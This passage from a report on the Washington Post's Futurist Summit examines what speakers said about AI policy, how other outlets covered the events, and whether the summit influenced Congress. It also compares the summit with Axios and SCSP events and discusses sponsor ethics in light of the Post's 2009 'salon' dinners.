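Easterly went further than Schumer in arguing for legislation, and applied the argument to the AI companies. In the session MeriTalk reported, she said their voluntary commitments had "no real teeth". She said the companies owed a duty to shareholders, and the government could not let them "continue to operate with complete impunity". IT Brew's *Voluntary agreements to fight deepfakes aren’t enough, CISA chief warns* (2024) applied the remark to the promises on deepfakes. Easterly also predicted that generative AI would "inflame" existing disinformation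 before the November vote.

Her main example came from her years in counterterrorism. Officials used to talk about al-Qaeda's chief bomb maker, and she asked the audience to imagine its "chief AI officer". She said she did not want to be "labeled as a doomer" and was an optimist about technology. She described the danger of people misusing AI and did not raise the possibility of AI escaping human control.

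Easterly's reasoning about shareholders is plausible but incomplete, because a company may also lose customers or face lawsuits if its product helps a terrorist. Her stronger argument is that the harm would fall mostly on people outside the company, so the company would not bear all of it.

Washington was still working on the problem two years later. The Trump administration issued an executive order on AI and cybersecurity on 2 June 2026, and a House subcommittee held a hearing that week. Its witnesses included a Google executive and the head of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, according to the House Homeland Security Committee's *AI, Cybersecurity Leaders Stress the Need for US Leadership* (2026). Ten days after the order, the Congressional Internet Caucus Academy's *AI Cybersecurity After the Executive Order* (2026) brought together speakers from Google, Comcast and elsewhere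 to discuss what should come next. Congress has yet to put binding safeguards on these companies, as Easterly had wanted it to do.

### Forecasts from investors and founders

Hoffman told the June summit that everyone could one day have an AI agent, a program that carries out tasks for its user. Washington Post Live also advertised his views on the risks of the next decade, but it highlighted his remarks about agents. Businesses adopted agents first. Sierra, a start-up co-founded by Bret Taylor, was selling companies such as SiriusXM and Sonos agents that answer customers' questions.

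Taylor, who also chaired OpenAI, spoke to the Post on 25 June, twelve days after the summit. His company, Sierra, listed the interview under the Futurist name in *Washington Post The Futurist The New Age of AI* (2024). He was franker about AI's downsides than one might expect from someone in both jobs. Washington Post Live's *Bret Taylor, Rebecca Mishuris and Lloyd Minor on how AI is revolutionizing* (2024) quotes him as calling the AI boom "a bit of a bubble" and saying that AI would "almost certainly" displace certain jobs. Investors nonetheless valued Sierra at $4.5 billion, about four times its value that January.

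### Public positions and later conduct

Speakers' statements at these events are good evidence of the positions they were willing to defend in public, though some had to defend them more than others. Capehart pressed Bry about weapons and missing footage, while Griffin answered questions in a segment that her own employer had bought. Neither kind of interview shows what a speaker thought in private, and a company can change its position later.

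In May 2023, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, asked Congress for an agency to license AI and for independent audits. OpenAI's Makanju discussed regulation at the Post ten months later. Axios' *Chris Lehane on OpenAI's policy strategy for new Trump era* (2025) reported that by March 2025 the company's policy chief wanted a voluntary arrangement in which the government could test models and, in return, OpenAI and its competitors would be shielded from liability under dozens of state AI laws.

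## What part the summit played in Washington's AI debate

The Futurist Summit mostly gave officials another place to repeat arguments they were already making in Washington. Other newsrooms reported a few of the interviews, and Schumer's made some news, but no source found so far links a bill, rule or spending decision to the event. The series ended after eight months, while the news company Axios has held a similar summit in Washington every year since 2023.

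### What other newsrooms reported

Schumer's October 2023 interview drew the most coverage. At least four outlets reported it, and each led with a different topic: The Hill with China, FedScoop with elections, MeriTalk with the $32 billion, and The Washington Times (2023) with the timetable for legislation.

Schumer's timetable was probably the most useful news for people who followed Congress. He said proposals would take "months-type time", not weeks or years. MeriTalk reported that he hoped to have legislation before the 2024 election and was willing to move some parts separately, such as watermarks for AI-generated content. He was roughly right about the proposals, since the Senate roadmap came out less than seven months later. But the roadmap left the bills to the committees, and Congress did not pass the law he hoped for.

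MeriTalk reported on Milley and Easterly at the June 2024 summit, and IT Brew reported on Easterly. Much of the known coverage was for specialist readers, since MeriTalk and FedScoop cover government technology and IT Brew covers corporate IT.

The five stories in The Hill, FedScoop, MeriTalk and The Washington Times quoted remarks from the summit, but none used the word "Futurist". FedScoop called the October event "a summit hosted by The Washington Post", and The Hill called it "a Washington Post Live event". The stories would have read much the same if Schumer had given the Post a standalone interview.

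The fullest account of the March 2024 summit comes from its sponsor, Mozilla, which published six "takeaways" on its blog. One covered the segment with Mozilla's own vice president, and the post left out the sessions on jobs, chips and drones. It is unclear how much independent coverage Makanju, Gelsinger and the other March guests received, or how much Ressa and Lee received in June.

### Use by policymakers

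The $32 billion figure is the best candidate for an idea that went from the summit into policy, because Roll Call's *Schumer proposes $32 billion annual spending under AI road map* (2024) reported it seven months later. But the figure dated from 2021, and Schumer was repeating what people had said at his own forum.

The interview may still have helped to publicise the figure, since the forums met behind closed doors, but Schumer had other ways to do that. The day before the summit, he told the Senate that everyone at the forum agreed the government had to be involved in AI (Senate Democrats, *Majority Leader Schumer Floor Remarks*). The Bipartisan Senate AI Working Group, which wrote the roadmap, traced its work to three briefings for senators in the summer of 2023 and to its later meetings with experts.

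The TikTok law is a weaker candidate, because the House had passed its bill before Warner and Young went on stage.

It is unclear whether any congressional report or think-tank paper cites the summit. Citations would miss some kinds of influence anyway. For example, a Senate aide might have met a useful expert over lunch at the Post without anyone recording it.

### Audience and awards

No audience figure has turned up for any of the three summits. The University of Maryland claimed "thousands" for the 2025 event, but it was a sponsor and had a reason to make the audience sound large. Its claim is also little evidence of attendance in 2023 and 2024.

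The summit's 2025 Webby nomination is evidence that it was well produced, not that it influenced policy. The June 2024 summit competed as a technology video, and only six of the 32 people credited in Washington Post Live's entry are journalists who appeared on stage.

### The same guests on other stages

Several of the Post's guests were regulars at Washington technology events. Young named elections as a priority for AI legislation at a Fortune event on 3 October 2023, The Washington Times reported. Schumer did the same at the Post three weeks later. In November, Young spoke at Axios's AI+ Summit in Washington. The other speakers included Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google; the homeland security secretary; and Klobuchar, whose bill on deceptive political ads Schumer had declined to discuss.

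Young had already discussed possible regulation of AI with Senator Maria Cantwell at a Post event on AI on 20 March 2018, according to *Transformers*, a note from the engineers' association IEEE-USA. The Futurist Summit was therefore a bigger version of something the paper had been doing for years.

Milley's forecast of robotic armies reached more people after he repeated it at an event held by Axios, a competitor of the Post, on 11 July 2024, four weeks after the summit. He said that robots and other smart machines could make up as much as a third of the American military within 10 to 15 years, according to Axios' *One-third of U.S. military could be robotic, Milley predicts* (2024). He had given the Post the same period but no share. The number made a better headline and made the forecast somewhat more testable, although it is still unclear how to measure whether a third of the military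 is robotic.

Ceder (2024) reported the forecast in the Army Times article *One third of US military could be robotic by 2039*. The OECD also listed it in its monitor of AI incidents and hazards, as *Milley predicts AI-powered robots will form one-third of US military* (2024). Only MeriTalk is known to have reported the version Milley gave the Post.

Easterly gave the Post something newer. In April 2024 she had recorded a podcast episode for the Washington AI Network, a group that hosts discussions of AI policy. The highlights in Washington AI Network's *CISA Director Jen Easterly, Georgia Secretary of State Brad Raffensperger* (2024) include much of her later argument. She said that governments had built and guarded nuclear weapons, whereas the companies building AI had an incentive to make profits for shareholders. She already wanted "guardrails", but she also said that "we really need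 to rely on" the companies to authenticate and label AI content. By June she was dismissing their voluntary commitments, and reporters covered this blunter position.

The summit also added demonstrations, such as Fowler's fake Schumer, and gave critics like Whittaker and Haugen a place on the programme in its first year. These improved the programme but hardly gave the Post a role in the debate that nobody else could fill. Schumer had unveiled his framework for AI legislation to another audience in June 2023. A year later, in a speech that the Washington AI Network released as a podcast, he praised that group for "helping make sure everyone has a seat at the table".

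### Axios and the AI+ Expo

Axios runs the closest equivalent to the Futurist Summit, a half-day event where journalists interview politicians and executives. The event has kept its name and city, and Axios' *WATCH LIVE* (2026) announced the "fourth annual" edition for 25 March 2026, at the end of a three-day series.

The Axios summit also attracted people the Post did not. Axios (2025) listed Anthropic chief executive Dario Amodei, the chairman of the Senate Commerce Committee and a senior White House adviser on AI for its event on 17 September 2025, six days before the Post's event in New York. None of the Futurist Summits had the head of a leading AI lab. A yearly event with a fixed name can build up such a guest list, though AI was also a much bigger political subject by 2025.

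The AI+ Expo is closer to a trade fair. The Special Competitive Studies Project (SCSP), a non-profit that works on technology and national security, holds it in Washington's convention centre. SCSP (2026) expected 20,000 people at the May 2026 edition, which had several stages, careers talks, workshops for teachers and a robot dog. The expo also draws serving leaders. Milley had retired as chairman of the Joint Chiefs by the time he spoke at the Post, but General Dan Caine held that job when he spoke at the expo in June 2025 and asked the technology industry for help, according to DOD News' *Caine calls on industry* (2025).

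| | Futurist Summit | Axios AI+ DC Summit | SCSP AI+ Expo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Format | Half a day of interviews and demonstrations | Half a day of interviews and demonstrations | Several days of talks, exhibits and workshops |
| Audience | Registered guests and a live stream | Invited guests and a live stream | 20,000 people expected in 2026 |
| Sponsors on stage | "Content from" segments | "View from the Top" segments | Unclear |
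| Known editions | Three, from October 2023 to June 2024 | Yearly, 2023 to 2026 | 2025 and 2026, at least |

Axios also relies on sponsors, and may give them a larger share of its speaking places than the Post does. Axios' *Gen. Mark Milley says we are amidst "the most fundamental change"* names GE Aerospace as the sponsor of the July 2024 event and describes "View from the Top" as a sponsored segment, in which a GE vice president talked about jet engines. For the 2026 summit, Axios (2026) had announced 17 outside speakers, six of them under "View from the Top". The Post gave sponsors' segments six of the 34 outside speaking places at its three summits, about half Axios' share.

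Adam Bry of Skydio was one of the six at Axios. He had been an editorial guest at the Post in March 2024, where he had to answer Capehart's questions about weapons and missing police footage. If the Axios label still means what it did in 2024, Skydio paid for his 2026 appearance. Two Anthropic executives were on the same list.

### The 2009 dinners and the Post's rules

Critics of sponsored news events fear that companies are buying access to officials and reporters, and that organisers will go easy on subjects that might upset a sponsor. Kelly McBride, an ethics specialist at the Poynter Institute, a journalism school, warned in Digiday's *How publishers navigate the ethics of live events* that if sponsors seem to get special access to a reporter, "then, people think the news is for sale". Publishers reply that they need the money, that they label what sponsors pay for, and that their editors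 control everything else.

In 2009 the Post's events office produced a flier for "salons", private dinners at the home of the publisher, Katharine Weymouth. Sponsoring one cost $25,000, and a series of 11 cost $250,000, according to CBS News, which published the wording. A sponsor's chief executive would join a discussion with Obama administration officials, members of Congress and the Post's own health-care journalists. The flier promised a place among "the select few who will actually get it done".

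The Post cancelled the dinners after an uproar. A spokeswoman said Weymouth and the executive editor, Marcus Brauchli, had known the dinners would bring in money, but she said the flier misrepresented the plan, the Los Angeles Times reported in *Washington Post cancels ‘salon’ plans after uproar*. Charles Pelton, whose office produced the flier, said there was "no intention to influence or peddle", according to CJR's *More on WaPo Salon Deal* (2009). The paper's ombudsman, Andrew Alexander, was unconvinced and called the affair "an ethical lapse of monumental proportions", as quoted in Romenesko's *Ombud*.

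About six months later, the Post wrote rules for its events. Its journalists would take part in company-sponsored events with newsmakers only on the record, according to Benton's *Washington Post sets policy for newsroom participation in sponsored events*. Sponsors would not decide an event's content or structure. As a "general rule", newsroom staff would join only events with "multiple sponsors", because with a single sponsor the Post could appear to promote that company's interests, especially if the company had a stake in the subject. The executive editor could grant exemptions. iMediaEthics' *Washington Post Issues Guidelines to Prevent another 'Salon-Gate'* gives the example of a company paying for a conference on a topic far from its own business.

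The March 2024 summit seems to conflict with that general rule. Mozilla, a technology company, was the only sponsor and used its segment to talk about AI policy. Thirteen Post journalists, most of them from the newsroom, were on the programme. The October and June summits had two sponsors each and would have complied, although IBM, Intel and Nasdaq also had interests in AI policy.

This doesn't prove that the Post broke its rules, because the executive editor may have granted an exemption or the paper may have dropped the rule by then. The Post's public summary of its ethics policy, as of February 2020, has no rule on sponsored live events, but the summary is explicitly incomplete. The Post's current rules for events could not be found.

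Sponsors also seem to have gained a larger role on stage. Around 2014, Digiday reported that sponsors at Post events could make introductory remarks, and that editors might invite them onto a panel if they were newsmakers. By 2024 sponsors had their own segments. ZNetwork's *Bank of America, the Washington Post and the Wall*, a critical article about an earlier lead sponsor, quotes the Post as promising that it "directs all editorial content including speakers, topics and moderators". Because that promise is limited to editorial content, it does not cover a sponsor's own segment.

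### Did the sponsors get more than a label?

The summits avoided the secrecy that was the worst feature of the 2009 plan. The interviews were public, so anyone could check whether an interviewer had gone easy on a guest. The programme also marked the sponsor segments.

The labels did not prevent all confusion. A photo caption in Mozilla's recap calls Koch, the outside host of its segment, "The Washington Post's Kathleen Koch". If the company that bought the segment misidentified its host, some of the audience probably did too. The confusion is a problem even if it was accidental, because an interview that looks like the Post's journalism is worth more to a sponsor than an advertisement.

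IBM's segment in June is open to a different objection. According to Digiday, The Atlantic let sponsors speak on panels if they had no economic interest in the outcome or if the panel included an opposing view. IBM sells AI and used the segment to argue for open innovation. It shared the stage with the head of the Partnership on AI, which IBM helped found in 2016. The session probably would not have met The Atlantic's standard, and including a critic of openly released models would have made it more informative.

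Intel was first a sponsor and then the employer of an editorial guest, which makes it the best case for examining sponsors' influence over the editorial programme. A week after Gelsinger's interview, Intel sponsored another Washington Post Live episode, *Microsoft's Jared Spataro and OSU's Ayanna Howard* (2024), which opened with an advertisement for the company's AI computers. That sequence looks bad, but any business editor would have wanted the interview, because the day before the summit the Biden administration had announced up to $8.5 billion in grants for Intel's chip factories.

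There is no direct evidence that a sponsor changed a question or kept a guest off the programme. Whittaker, Haugen and Revanur all criticized the technology industry at a summit that IBM and Intel paid for, although social media companies and the big AI developers were more obvious targets than either sponsor. But it would be hard for outsiders to tell if sponsorship had softened the agenda, because the missing sessions would never have been proposed.

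McBride's worry about access applies more to the parts of the day without cameras. In March, for example, the Post invited guests to "network with top Post writers" over lunch. It is unclear whether sponsors got introductions there that other guests did not. WP Intelligence now advertises private gatherings to executives and policymakers. These are closer in form to the 2009 dinners than the summits were, and it is also unclear whether they are on the record.
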